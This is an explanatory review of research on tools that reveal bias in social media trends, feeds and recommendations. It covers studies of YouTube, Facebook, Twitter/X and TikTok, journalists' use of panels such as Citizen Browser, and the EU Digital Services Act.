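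A tool that searched for a trend's promoters the next day would have found none of these tweets, while one that recorded tweets as they appeared would have found them but given a more misleading result. Some of the accounts belonged to ordinary people, whose faces appeared in their profile pictures. If attackers hijack accounts more or less at random, the hijacked accounts will resemble Twitter's users as a whole. The tool could then report that an unusually representative group of users had chosen a fake trend, such as the one advertising a café.

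The same data can also expose the attack. Elmas and colleagues used a 1% sample of tweets, as Chakraborty and colleagues had done, and their sample also recorded deletions. They flagged a trend if at least four, and more than 45%, of its random-word tweets had been deleted. On trends they had labelled by hand and set aside for testing, this rule found 98.9% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The rule works only if attackers post random words, so they could evade it by writing coherent tweets.

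Another warning sign is harder to remove. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) notes that the attackers reuse the same set of accounts, so a tool could check whether unrelated trends have suspiciously similar lists of promoters. Elmas and colleagues found no reliable sign of this attack outside Turkey, so there is no reason to think it distorted the American results, though other kinds of fake account may have.

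### Did the platform cause the gap?

A tool with data from enough real people, all correctly labelled, may report that conservatives watch more partisan videos on YouTube than moderates do. YouTube may be recommending those videos to them, or they may be looking for them. Records of what people watched do not show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. A test account that clicks on whatever comes first has the opposite problem, because there is no real person's behaviour to compare it with.

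*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. It used the viewing histories of real people from a US panel run by the research company Nielsen. For each of 125 people, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four accounts.

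After that, the accounts followed different rules. One continued with the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. Another always played the first video in the sidebar, a third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the home page. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

Effect of the user's preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

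The result was usually positive, meaning that the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person. It would have been negative if YouTube were drawing people towards extremes. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news, but for heavy viewers of far-right channels, the recommendations led to clearly more moderate videos than the ones they had watched. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty more such videos would widen it by about one standard deviation.

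In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the home page after 90, and the home page changed more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing its typical viewer towards the far right in early 2023, when the experiments took place. It does not apply to the period before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, and the viewing histories came only from desktop computers. The experiment also took people's preferences as given, but the real people had been using YouTube with recommendations switched on, perhaps for years, and the recommendations may have helped to form those preferences. A recommender can also be more moderate than a far-right viewer while still offering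 that person more partisan videos than it offers anyone else. The bots measured the first of these and Split Screen would show the second, so the two results would not conflict.

Sometimes the platform and its users both contribute to a bias. Pagan and colleagues had three language models select the best 10 posts from batches of 100. Even when given only the text, the models picked older people's posts more often. Authors aged 65 and over had a share of the selected posts that was 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected ones. About 49% of their posts in the data were about news and social issues, compared with 15% for authors under 25, and the models strongly favoured that subject. The resulting advantage depended on both the older authors' choice of subject and the models' preference for it. Subject was only part of the explanation, because allowing for subject, length,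 tone and similar features typically reduced the demographic differences by only about a third.

### Making a panel resemble the public

Volunteers rarely match the population, so researchers give more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose a panel is 70% women, and political posts make up 16% of what women receive and 22% of what men receive. The plain average is 17.8%. If women are 51% of the population, each woman should count as 0.51/0.70, or 0.73 of a person, and each man as 0.49/0.30, or 1.63. The weighted average is 18.9%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the result depends heavily on a small number of men. A panel of 1,000 weighted this way is about as precise as an unweighted panel of 850.

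*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) applied a method of this kind to 1,115 Americans recruited through a survey company. The participants stated their age, gender and ethnicity and shared the list of Facebook pages and groups they followed. Women were over-represented and people under 25 were scarce, so the researchers weighted the results by all three characteristics. They estimated that about 18% of posts from the pages and groups that an average user followed were political. The figure was 12% for people aged 18 to 24 and 25% for those aged 65 or over.

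Weighting cannot correct for differences that the researchers did not measure. A 22-year-old who gives an app access to a Facebook account for a survey payment may follow different pages from a 22-year-old who refuses. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Split Screen could compare Biden and Trump voters without equal numbers of each, but its Trump voters had to resemble other Trump voters, and The Markup had found Trump voters hard to recruit.

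The 18% figure also describes what people could have seen, not what Facebook showed them, because Zaman and colleagues collected everything that a sample of the followed pages and groups had posted, before any ranking. According to Meta's reports, followed pages and groups supplied only 30% to 40% of what people viewed in their feeds in 2021 and 2022. The study is therefore a poor guide to a typical feed, but it usefully complements a tool like Split Screen. If the pages older people follow are already twice as political as those younger people follow, a similar gap between their feeds is not evidence that Facebook's ranking treats the two groups differently.

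Tools can mislabel posts as well as people. Zaman and colleagues used a language model to decide which posts were political, and it was right for 97% of 500 test posts. If it mislabeled 3% of political posts and 3% of other posts, a true political share of 16% would appear as 18%. That two-point error is as large as many of the gaps that display tools report.

### What a sound tool should publish

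Most of the information that readers need to judge a result is cheap for a builder to provide.

| What to publish | How to obtain it | When a reader should be wary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each group | Ask users how they describe themselves and compare the answers with the labels | There is only one overall figure, or the groups differ widely |
| The number of people behind each result, with a 95% interval | Count the classified users | The interval includes the baseline |
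| The share of people left out, topic by topic | Count the users without a label | The share is unusually high for this topic |
| A placebo comparison | Split the panel in two at random and run the same page | The random halves differ almost as much as the real groups |
| Signs of manipulation | Record deleted posts and look for the same promoters behind unrelated topics | Many early posts have disappeared |
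| Results with and without weights | Calculate both | The conclusion depends on the weights |
| The gap before ranking | Record what the accounts a person follows have posted | The gap is already there |

The placebo comparison is the most useful of these checks for a page that ranks items by gap size, because it shows readers what the top of the list would look like if there were no bias. It also needs no new data.

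Measuring accuracy for each group takes more work, but it lets a builder correct the results. If the software labels 88% of each gender correctly, dividing a reported gap of 15.2 points by 0.76 recovers the true gap of 20. Random sampling is an inefficient way to test accuracy for small groups. Measuring an error rate of about a third to within 5 points takes roughly 350 people from the group. Black women were about 7% of the users whom Face++ classified, so a builder would need almost 5,000 randomly chosen pictures to find 350 Black women. The 100 pictures in the original test would have included about seven.

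## Does seeing the bias change what users trust and do?

People who see a measurement of bias may notice something they had missed, trust the platform more or less, or behave differently. Researchers have rarely measured all three in one study, and a change in one is weak evidence of a change in another. Some studies showed users a picture of their own contacts or feed, while others put a warning or label beside individual results.

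### Do people change whom they follow?

Matias built FollowBias to show Twitter users what percentage of the accounts they followed belonged to women, and to track whether they then changed their behaviour. In the first of two field trials, with 61 participants, people who used the app were 45 percentage points more likely to increase the share of women among the accounts they followed within a week. In the second, with 78 participants, Matias and his colleagues found no effect.

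The 45-point figure reflects how many people made a change, however small. Someone who follows 500 accounts, 150 of them women, would count as a success after following one more woman, which raises the share from 30% to 30.1%. The figure is also based on only 61 people. If half used the app and the other half served as a comparison group, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20 to 70 points.

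The second trial does not prove that the app was useless. If it used the same measure and split its participants evenly, it would almost certainly have detected another 45-point effect, but it could easily have missed a 20-point one. Together, the trials suggest that the true effect is smaller than the first trial found, or that it depends on who takes part, as value-consistency theory predicts.

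Gillani, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I*, tested a tool called Social Mirror. It showed about 900 Twitter accounts that had discussed the 2016 US election as dots, with lines between accounts that followed each other. Users guessed which dot was their own and then saw their true position. They also received a score from 0 to 1 for the political diversity of their connections. The researchers invited 1,273 people in the summer of 2017, and 93 took part, typically for less than six minutes.

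Each participant saw one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, all the dots were grey. In the second, colours showed whether each account leaned left or right. The third had the same colours and suggested up to five accounts with opposing views to follow. Before and after the session, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that most of their political connections shared their views. Only 53 people answered both times.

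| Version | Agreement before | Change | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey network | 3.47 | +0.11 | 3.58 |
| Coloured network | 3.24 | +0.53 | 3.77 |
| Coloured network with suggestions | 3.88 | −0.17 | 3.71 |

Gillani and colleagues conclude that the colours made people more aware of living in an echo chamber and that the suggestions had the opposite effect. The table supports a simpler reading, because the two groups that saw colours happened to start far apart and ended in almost the same place. Both displays may have given people the same impression of their networks, or the answers may have drifted back towards the average, as extreme answers tend to do.

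The display had no detectable effect on behaviour. One, two and three weeks later, the political diversity of the accounts participants followed had changed no more than it had for 81 users whom the researchers never contacted. The news links participants shared did not change either. The comparison is imperfect because participants had chosen to accept an invitation, so they might have differed from the uncontacted users anyway.

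Gillani and colleagues did find differences when they compared the three versions with each other. They measured diversity as −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)], where p is the share of followed accounts that lean left. This is zero if all the accounts lean the same way and highest if they split evenly. After three weeks, the accounts followed by people who had seen the coloured network without suggestions had become less diverse than those followed by people who had seen the grey one. The difference was 0.004 in a group that had started at about 0.47. By a rough calculation, that is one or two accounts out of the 667 that the median member followed. With fewer than 20 people per version and several comparisons, the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool backfired.

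Seven of the 35 people who received suggestions followed at least one of the accounts. This modest result came from giving people something easy to do right after they saw the imbalance. Some of the people invited rejected the whole idea. One replied that society "can not afford to put all the social burden on individuals", which is also the main objection to tools that rely on self-correction.

### When is lower trust better judgement?

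A tool that makes people trust a platform less does not necessarily help them. Suppose people rate how well each of ten trends reflects public opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. Five trends reflect it well and five do not, but nobody can tell which are which without a tool.

| Invented ratings | Trends that reflect opinion well | Trends that do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tool | 6 | 6 | 6 |
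| With tool A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| With tool B | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Both tools lower average trust, but only tool B has taught people which trends to believe. Tool A has just made them more cynical. If a study reported only average trust, tool A would look more powerful, and readers couldn't tell that it had taught people nothing.

Hotel ratings provide the clearest case of justified distrust. *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three websites. One site's algorithm produced ratings up to 37% higher than the others, particularly for hotels of low to medium quality. A hotel that scored 5 out of 10 elsewhere could score almost 7 there. A later paper on search rankings identifies the site as Booking.com.

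The researchers studied 162 reviewers who had discovered this bias themselves, without a display tool. Instead of just describing their stay, these people used their reviews to warn others about the rating system. Some tried to work out how the site calculated its scores, some tried to correct the score, and some made clear that the site had broken their trust. They were right to trust the ratings less, because the ratings were inflated.

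The study cannot show how an average customer would react to the same information, because it covers only people who noticed the bias and cared enough to write about it. Most customers probably do start out trusting reviews. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), which examines how to make people aware of bias in online reviews, cites research in which 87% of consumers read reviews and 79% trusted them as much as personal recommendations. Hotel guests could also compare the score with the room they had slept in, but someone who reads a trending list has no comparable experience of the crowd behind it and would have to rely on a tool's account of the bias.

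*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, 25 of whom did not know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. Those who knew had not been members for significantly longer, but they opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the others. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, partly because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post had reached.

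The researchers then showed every participant FeedVis, which displayed all their friends' recent posts beside the ones Facebook had put in their feed. Another screen sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. Eleven of the people who had not known about the filter realized they had misjudged friends whose posts Facebook had hidden. Some had thought a friend never posted, and others had thought a friend did not feel close enough to share things with them. Learning the real reason helped them judge those friends more accurately, whatever effect it had on their opinion of Facebook.

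Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the missing posts. But many then found that the hidden posts were largely birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that did not concern them. By the end of the session, 21 had come to appreciate the filter. When they could correct Facebook's choices, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. A tool that showed only how many posts were missing might have left them angry, because the content of the posts changed their minds.

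Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Some of the six trusted the feed less because they worried about what they were missing, and one participant had stopped using Facebook.

The paper also reports that 83% of participants had changed how they used Facebook. That would be 25 people, but the paper elsewhere mentions nine who reported no change, which would leave 21. Either number is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because nobody checked the answers against records of what people did and there was no comparison group. The email also gave examples of possible changes, such as liking more posts or switching to the "Most Recent" setting. Participants reported both, and switching to "Most Recent" was among the most common changes.

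The kind of information people receive can matter as much as the amount. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course whose fellow students had graded their essays. One randomly chosen group saw only their final grade. A second group also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. A third group read this explanation and also saw the original grades and the adjustments. Everyone rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec combined these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

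Among people whose grade was well below the one they had given themselves, average trust was 3.02 with no explanation, 3.72 with the explanation, and 2.77 with the explanation and the original grades. Among people whose grade was about what they expected, the averages were 4.18, 3.70 and 3.89, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kizilcec concludes that designers should offer some transparency but not too much. The six groups averaged only 17 people, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

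The explanation assured people that the procedure was fair, while the original grades drew their attention back to a disappointing result. A bias display tool is more like the original grades, because it reports an unequal result, usually without a reassuring explanation. Kizilcec also did not test whether the grades were accurate. If some were wrong, the people who regained their trust after reading the explanation had become easier to mislead.

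People's interests also affect their reactions. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) found that users of a reviewing platform questioned or defended its algorithm depending partly on what they gained from it. After the researchers made the algorithm more transparent, users said they would either write future reviews to suit it or leave. People often fail to carry out such intentions. But if users of a trends tool learned to write for the algorithm, for example by posting in sudden bursts, they would change the crowd that the tool was measuring.

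### Warnings beside the biased list

FollowBias and Social Mirror gave people information that they had to remember when they next used Twitter. A tool can instead put a warning next to the biased list. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested such warnings on 3,600 people, most of them American, using a mock search engine.

Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to search for information before answering again. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but the order differed by group. The 15 pages that favoured Cameron came first for one group, the 15 that favoured Miliband came first for another, and the two kinds alternated for the rest.

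A third of the participants saw no warning. Another third saw a banner that stated that the ranking was biased and named the candidate it favoured. The rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that page supported. Epstein and colleagues measured the effect of a biased ranking as (x′ − x)/x, where x is the number of people who supported the favoured candidate before the search and x′ is the number afterwards.

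| Warning | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | People who showed awareness of the bias | Rise among aware people | Rise among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

A rise of 39% is relative to the favoured candidate's initial supporters, not to all voters. If 400 out of 800 people supported the candidate at first, a 39% rise would bring the number to 556, a net gain of about 20% of the whole group. The same measure has caused confusion before. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig quotes Epstein's statement about the original 2015 experiments that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" could be shifted, which sounds as if four in five people had switched.

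The warnings clearly weakened the influence of the ranking, even though most people did not mention any bias. Adding labels to the banner reduced the rise in votes by a further 8.3 points but hardly changed awareness. Without a warning, the few people who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not. Noticing bias unaided evidently gave people no protection, though those who noticed may have differed from the others in ways the experiment did not control. The measure of awareness also missed people, because it counted only those who said something about the results had bothered them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted".

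The labels seem to have worked by showing people where to look. Only the version with labels significantly changed which pages people opened and how long they stayed. Clicks and reading time jumped at the sixteenth result, the first to favour the other candidate. A trends tool could do the same by listing the rival hashtags that other groups promoted about the same event, instead of giving only a percentage.

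A specific warning is probably better than a vague one. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment on vaccine searches by Ludolph and others, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear facts accompanied them. But a wrong warning does more harm when it is specific. Every warning in the mock search engine was correct, because the researchers had created the bias themselves. The labelled version also increased the number of people who moved away from the favoured candidate. If a real tool wrongly reported a bias, it might push people away from a candidate who had no advantage.

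The experiment was easier than real life in other ways. Most participants had no stake in a British election, knew little about Miliband and searched only once, with a query they could not change. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested labels under ordinary conditions, in people's own social media feeds and search results. The labels came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them.

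After three weeks, Aslett and colleagues detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. The labels also did not improve people's judgement of popular misinformation about Black Lives Matter and Covid-19, and the sample was large enough to rule out even small effects. However, they also present suggestive evidence of a larger effect that these averages do not reveal.

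The effects of the search warnings and the NewsGuard labels can't be compared directly, because the search experiment asked people how they would vote and the NewsGuard study recorded what they read. Labels might still do less in daily life, because most people seldom come across unreliable news sites, so labels on those sites have few chances to influence them. In the search experiment, everyone in the two biased groups saw a heavily skewed ranking. A trends tool would have more chances than the labels, since most of the trends that Chakraborty and colleagues tested had promoters who differed from Twitter's users, though perhaps often only slightly.

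### Changing the feed instead of describing it

Researchers have recently run much larger trials in which a browser extension rearranged people's feeds without showing them any measurement of bias. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* describes one such study, published in *Science*, of more than 1,200 volunteers who used X during ten days before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts expressing attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts well down the feed for some people and slightly up for others.

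People who saw fewer of the posts felt warmer towards the opposing side than people with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more felt colder. The difference was two to three degrees on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. Martin Saveski, who co-wrote the study, had earlier worked on Social Mirror.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Facebook, Reddit and X. The study followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the same election and randomly assigned most of them to one of five alternative rankings. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added stories from 95 credible news organisations. The other 2,729 people, the control group, kept the platforms' normal rankings.

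Across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers compare this with an average increase of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of that increase. A broader index of polarization improved by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy with the other side, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 20 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 20 seconds on X.

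Both trials used the feeling thermometer, and their effects were similar in size although one lasted ten days and the other six months. But in earlier experiments with Meta, researchers gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. What the new ranking promotes or demotes apparently matters more than simply replacing the old one.

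None of the display studies used a feeling thermometer, so we cannot say that changing a feed reduces hostility more than showing people its bias does. The closest measure is Social Mirror's question about whether participants would like to talk to a Twitter user who did not share their views. The coloured network alone did not change the answers. The version with suggested accounts lowered them by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which could well be chance.

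The search experiment does allow a direct comparison between warning users and correcting the ranking, because it tested both with the same web pages and the same measure. The most detailed warning still left a 13.8% rise in votes for the favoured candidate. When the results alternated between the candidates, the effect disappeared. If the aim is to stop a skewed ranking from influencing people, correcting it is better than warning them about it.

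Correcting a biased ranking is also harder outside a laboratory. Epstein and colleagues knew which two candidates needed equal treatment and could give each 15 pages. A trending list has no such obvious arrangement, so someone would first have to choose a baseline. In the feed trials, researchers made comparable choices for participants, who did not know which ranking they had received. Showing users the bias leaves that choice to them, but the effect is smaller and less certain.

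### A missing test

None of these studies tested a tool that shows the gender, race or age of the people behind a trend, or one that shows how the feeds of two groups differ, as Split Screen did. FollowBias covered the gender of accounts that people had chosen to follow, and the search warnings were about a ranking that researchers had deliberately skewed. The claim that Who-Makes-Trends helped people read trends correctly is therefore still a reasonable guess.

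A trial could test, at moderate cost, whether showing users who promoted a trend helps them judge public opinion more accurately. Researchers could show people political hashtags from an archive and ask what percentage of the public shares the view each one expresses. One group would see only the hashtag. A second would also see who had promoted it, next to the baseline. A third would see a general warning that trends may be unrepresentative, to test whether the figures do more than make people suspicious. Researchers would then compare the estimates with an opinion poll on the same issues. If participants' average errors have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, 700 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point improvement.

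A trial should include some hashtags whose promoters match the public in age, race and gender but hold a minority view. People who see balanced percentages might trust these trends more than they should, and a trial that used only lopsided trends would not show this effect.

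## How have journalists and regulators used these tools?

Journalists have used the data behind these tools to find stories, check companies' claims about themselves, and give readers something to explore. Regulators, unlike journalists, can order a platform to hand over its internal records. They have relied mainly on that power, and it is hard to tell how much the public tools have contributed to their cases.

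### Finding a story

In early 2021, The Markup used its Citizen Browser panel to find out which Facebook users were seeing official information about Covid-19. The panel had more than 2,500 members, who reported their own race. *Official Information About COVID-19 Is Reaching Fewer Black People on Facebook* (2021) covers 464 sponsored posts from public health agencies between 1 December and 1 March. The table shows how many panel members saw at least one of these posts, and how many saw one from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

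| Panelists | Saw a post from any agency | Saw a post from HHS |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3% | 1.5% |
| White | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Latino | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 9.5% | Under 1% |

Chance could explain some of the gap between black and white panelists. If the panel had 200 black members, the 3% who saw a post would be six people, compared with about 13 if they had been as likely as white members to see one. A share that low would occur by chance about 2% of the time, or about 10% of the time if the panel had only 100 black members.

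The cause is harder to establish. Part of the gap may reflect where panelists lived, because some of the posts came from city and state health departments, which have little reason to advertise to people elsewhere. The results for Asian panelists fit this explanation. They were the most likely of the four groups to see a post from any agency but the least likely to see one from HHS, so nearly all the posts they saw must have come from other agencies. But looking at HHS alone should remove most of the effect of location, and black panelists still saw fewer of its posts than white panelists did.

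Even then, HHS may have chosen an audience that included few black users, or Facebook's software may have delivered the posts unevenly within that audience. Facebook replied that it neither offers targeting by race nor uses race data to show advertisements, and that the panel was too small to be accurate. The Markup had found a disparity worth investigating, but only Facebook and HHS had the records that could explain it, and neither answered the newsroom's questions about how HHS had targeted the posts.

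Before Germany's election in September 2021, The Markup and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used a separate panel of 473 German Facebook users. Over about eight weeks, The Markup's *Germany’s Far-Right Political Party, the AfD, Is Dominating Facebook This Election* (2021) counted posts from pages with a party's name in their title. Posts from pages promoting the far-right AfD appeared more than 3,200 times, compared with about 850 for the centre-right CDU/CSU and 760 for the centre-left SPD. But the panel had fewer self-declared supporters of the AfD (44) than of the CDU/CSU (82) or the SPD (62).

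Most of the AfD's lead came from its own supporters, who saw an average of 55 AfD posts each, or about 2,420 altogether. That was three-quarters of all AfD posts seen. CDU/CSU supporters saw an average of six posts from their own side, or about 490 altogether. Excluding each party's own supporters leaves roughly 780 AfD posts and 360 CDU/CSU posts, which reduces the AfD's lead from nearly four to one to about two to one. The Markup also reported that AfD posts reached fewer individual panelists than posts from the CDU/CSU or the Greens, so "dominating" is a fair description of the number of posts but not of the number of people who saw them.

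The AfD may have achieved this even if Facebook's ranking did not favour it. The party had more than 200 active pages in the data, and someone who follows a dozen local branches will see more party posts than someone who follows one national page. Researchers interviewed for the article also thought that the party's angry, emotional style suited a system that promotes posts that get reactions. Citizen Browser did not record which pages people followed, so its data could not be used to distinguish between these explanations.

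Süddeutsche Zeitung had data better suited to this question from another project that year. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated systems, asked hundreds of volunteers to follow a selection of politicians or parties on Instagram. A browser plug-in it had built recorded where those accounts' posts appeared in the volunteers' timelines. Posts from the far right appeared higher up, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm*. Because the volunteers had followed these accounts on request, the result depended less on their own political choices. The far right's posts may still have ranked higher because they attracted more likes and comments.

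The Guardian had used automated viewers for a similar purpose in 2018. AlgoTransparency's *Our impact* lists a 2 February article, "Fiction is outperforming reality", as the newspaper's first to feature the project's work on YouTube and the 2016 US election. Guillaume Chaslot could supply an insider's explanation and a large set of recommendations collected from outside the company. He described a lean towards Donald Trump that a reporter watching YouTube on one computer could not have seen.

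The data could not show how many people had followed those recommendations. Chaslot gave MIT Technology Review the example of a video with 2.5 million views. Only YouTube knew how often it had recommended the video. The figure might have been 50 million, or only 500,000, with people sharing the video among themselves. In the second case, recommendations would account for only a fifth of the views even if every one had been clicked.

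### Testing X with new accounts

In 2025, the British broadcaster Sky News tested whether X favoured right-wing politics. According to GIJN, an international network for investigative journalists, the team created nine accounts that imitated British users with left-wing, right-wing or neutral interests. Over two weeks, it collected 90,000 posts from the accounts' "For You" feeds. The team worked with academics to classify the politics of nearly 6,000 of the posts' 22,000 authors, using a language model.

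More than 60% of the political content came from right-wing authors, and the neutral accounts received about twice as much right-wing as left-wing material. The result for the neutral accounts is more useful because X had no political history from which to guess what they wanted. But new accounts are not typical of X's users, and 90,000 posts from nine accounts are much less informative than 90,000 from thousands of people. If X happened to steer one account towards a particular subject on its first day, that could affect thousands of the posts in the sample.

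The 60% figure also lacks a baseline, and right-wing authors may have written a similar share of all the political posts available to British users. Comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one partly addresses this problem. Zhuravskaya and colleagues did this in a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active US users of X, summarised by Nature Asia. They randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and used a browser extension to collect the feeds' contents. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from activists, and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets.

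The experiment makes the Sky News finding more believable, because two quite different methods showed a lean in the same direction. It does not confirm the British figure of 60%, because it took place in another country two years earlier and X has since changed its recommendation software.

### Checking a company's claim

Facebook usually responded to Citizen Browser stories by saying that the panel was too small to represent its users. That is a reasonable objection to a claim about how often something happens. The objection is much weaker when Facebook has said that something never happens, because a few clear counterexamples can disprove that, however unusual the people who supplied them.

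The Markup used the panel in this way to show that Facebook was still recommending political groups after saying it had stopped, which led Senator Ed Markey to write to the company, according to The Markup's *Citizen Browser* series page. Another story tested Facebook's late 2021 announcement that advertisers would no longer be able to target people using interest categories related to race, religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. More than three months after the change was supposed to take effect, the reporters found that advertisers could still do so through obvious substitutes, according to Waller, the project's manager, in *Citizen Browser*.

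An example of a forbidden recommendation or a surviving advertising category is also easy to check, because Facebook can look it up and say whether it is genuine. Facebook would have to publish much more data to settle a disagreement about whether 3% of black users saw a health notice. However, a counterexample does not show how widespread a problem is. If a company promises to remove all political recommendations and removes 99% of them, a remaining example shows that it broke its promise, but the public may care more that most of them are gone.

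This work required more than a public page. Waller reports that Citizen Browser gathered 20 million posts, 57 million group recommendations and 3 million targeted advertisements from over 3,500 Americans and 600 Germans. The project trained journalists to use the data. Split Screen showed only a small part of the data, and journalists could not have produced the Covid-19 story from it because it did not compare users by race.

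### Giving readers something to explore

Split Screen let readers look for differences that no reporter had chosen to write about. The Markup also used it for examples in its own articles. In January 2022, *One Year After the Capitol Riot* used it to compare what Biden and Trump voters were seeing on Facebook. Articles from the public broadcaster NPR about the omicron variant and better masks were more common in Biden voters' feeds. Trump voters were more likely to see stories from the conservative Daily Wire and its petition against vaccine mandates. Facebook was also far more likely to recommend a Christian meme group to Trump voters.

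These examples make the difference easy to picture, and readers could browse the page for others, but the numbers on the article's main subject are less striking. In the week before the anniversary, 24% of Biden voters (98 of 406) and 18% of Trump voters (27 of 147) saw a news story that mentioned the riot or the Capitol. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 13 points, so Facebook may have shown such stories to both groups equally often.

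The Markup was more interested in how the stories differed. Biden voters saw reports on the congressional investigation, while some Trump voters saw an opinion piece mocking journalists' accounts of the day. But the most common story among the Biden voters reached six of them, and the opinion piece reached two Trump voters. Split Screen, The Markup's public tool, normally required at least seven panelists before displaying an item. The reporters could use these stories because they had the full data, but the evidence was too thin to meet the tool's usual threshold.

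A Facebook spokesman had told The Markup a year earlier that people with different politics also see different news sources on television. The comparison is partly fair, but television viewers can easily switch to the other side's channel, while Facebook users had no way to look at another person's feed. Split Screen gave them an approximate view of one.

### What European law requires

Four articles of the Digital Services Act are directly relevant to recommendation. Article 27 applies to all online platforms except those run by small companies. The other three apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

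| Article | What the platform must do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender system and how users can change them | A description in the terms and conditions |
| 34 | Assess the serious risks its service creates for society, at least once a year | A published report, possibly with confidential parts removed |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | A description of the measures |
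| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling | A setting |

Under Article 27, a platform must name the criteria that matter most and explain why some matter more than others. The article covers information such as "We show you videos similar to those you have watched."

Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant to bias. They require platforms to consider how their recommender systems contribute to risks such as harm to elections, public health, media pluralism and the right not to suffer discrimination. A risk assessment could therefore cover unequal exposure to vaccine information or a party's unusual prominence before an election. But a platform can describe and rate such a risk in words. None of the four articles requires it to show the public how exposure differs between groups, so a tool like Split Screen would still provide information that platforms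 do not have to publish.

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined how TikTok's 2025 risk report covered "Concentrated Content", meaning repeated videos on themes that may harm people who see too many of them. TikTok rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, but these ratings applied to a broad category that also included extended use and social comparison, so they may reveal little about Concentrated Content itself.

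The main safeguard was software that avoids recommending similar videos in a row, but the report did not state how much repetition TikTok allowed. To support the lower rating, the report cited TikTok's removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the software deals with videos TikTok permits, so the number of banned videos TikTok removes cannot show whether a user still receives a fifth permitted video about the same subject.

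### The case against TikTok's feed

The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. It has since issued several sets of preliminary findings, including one in February 2026 on features it considered addictive, among them the personalised recommender system. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram that July.

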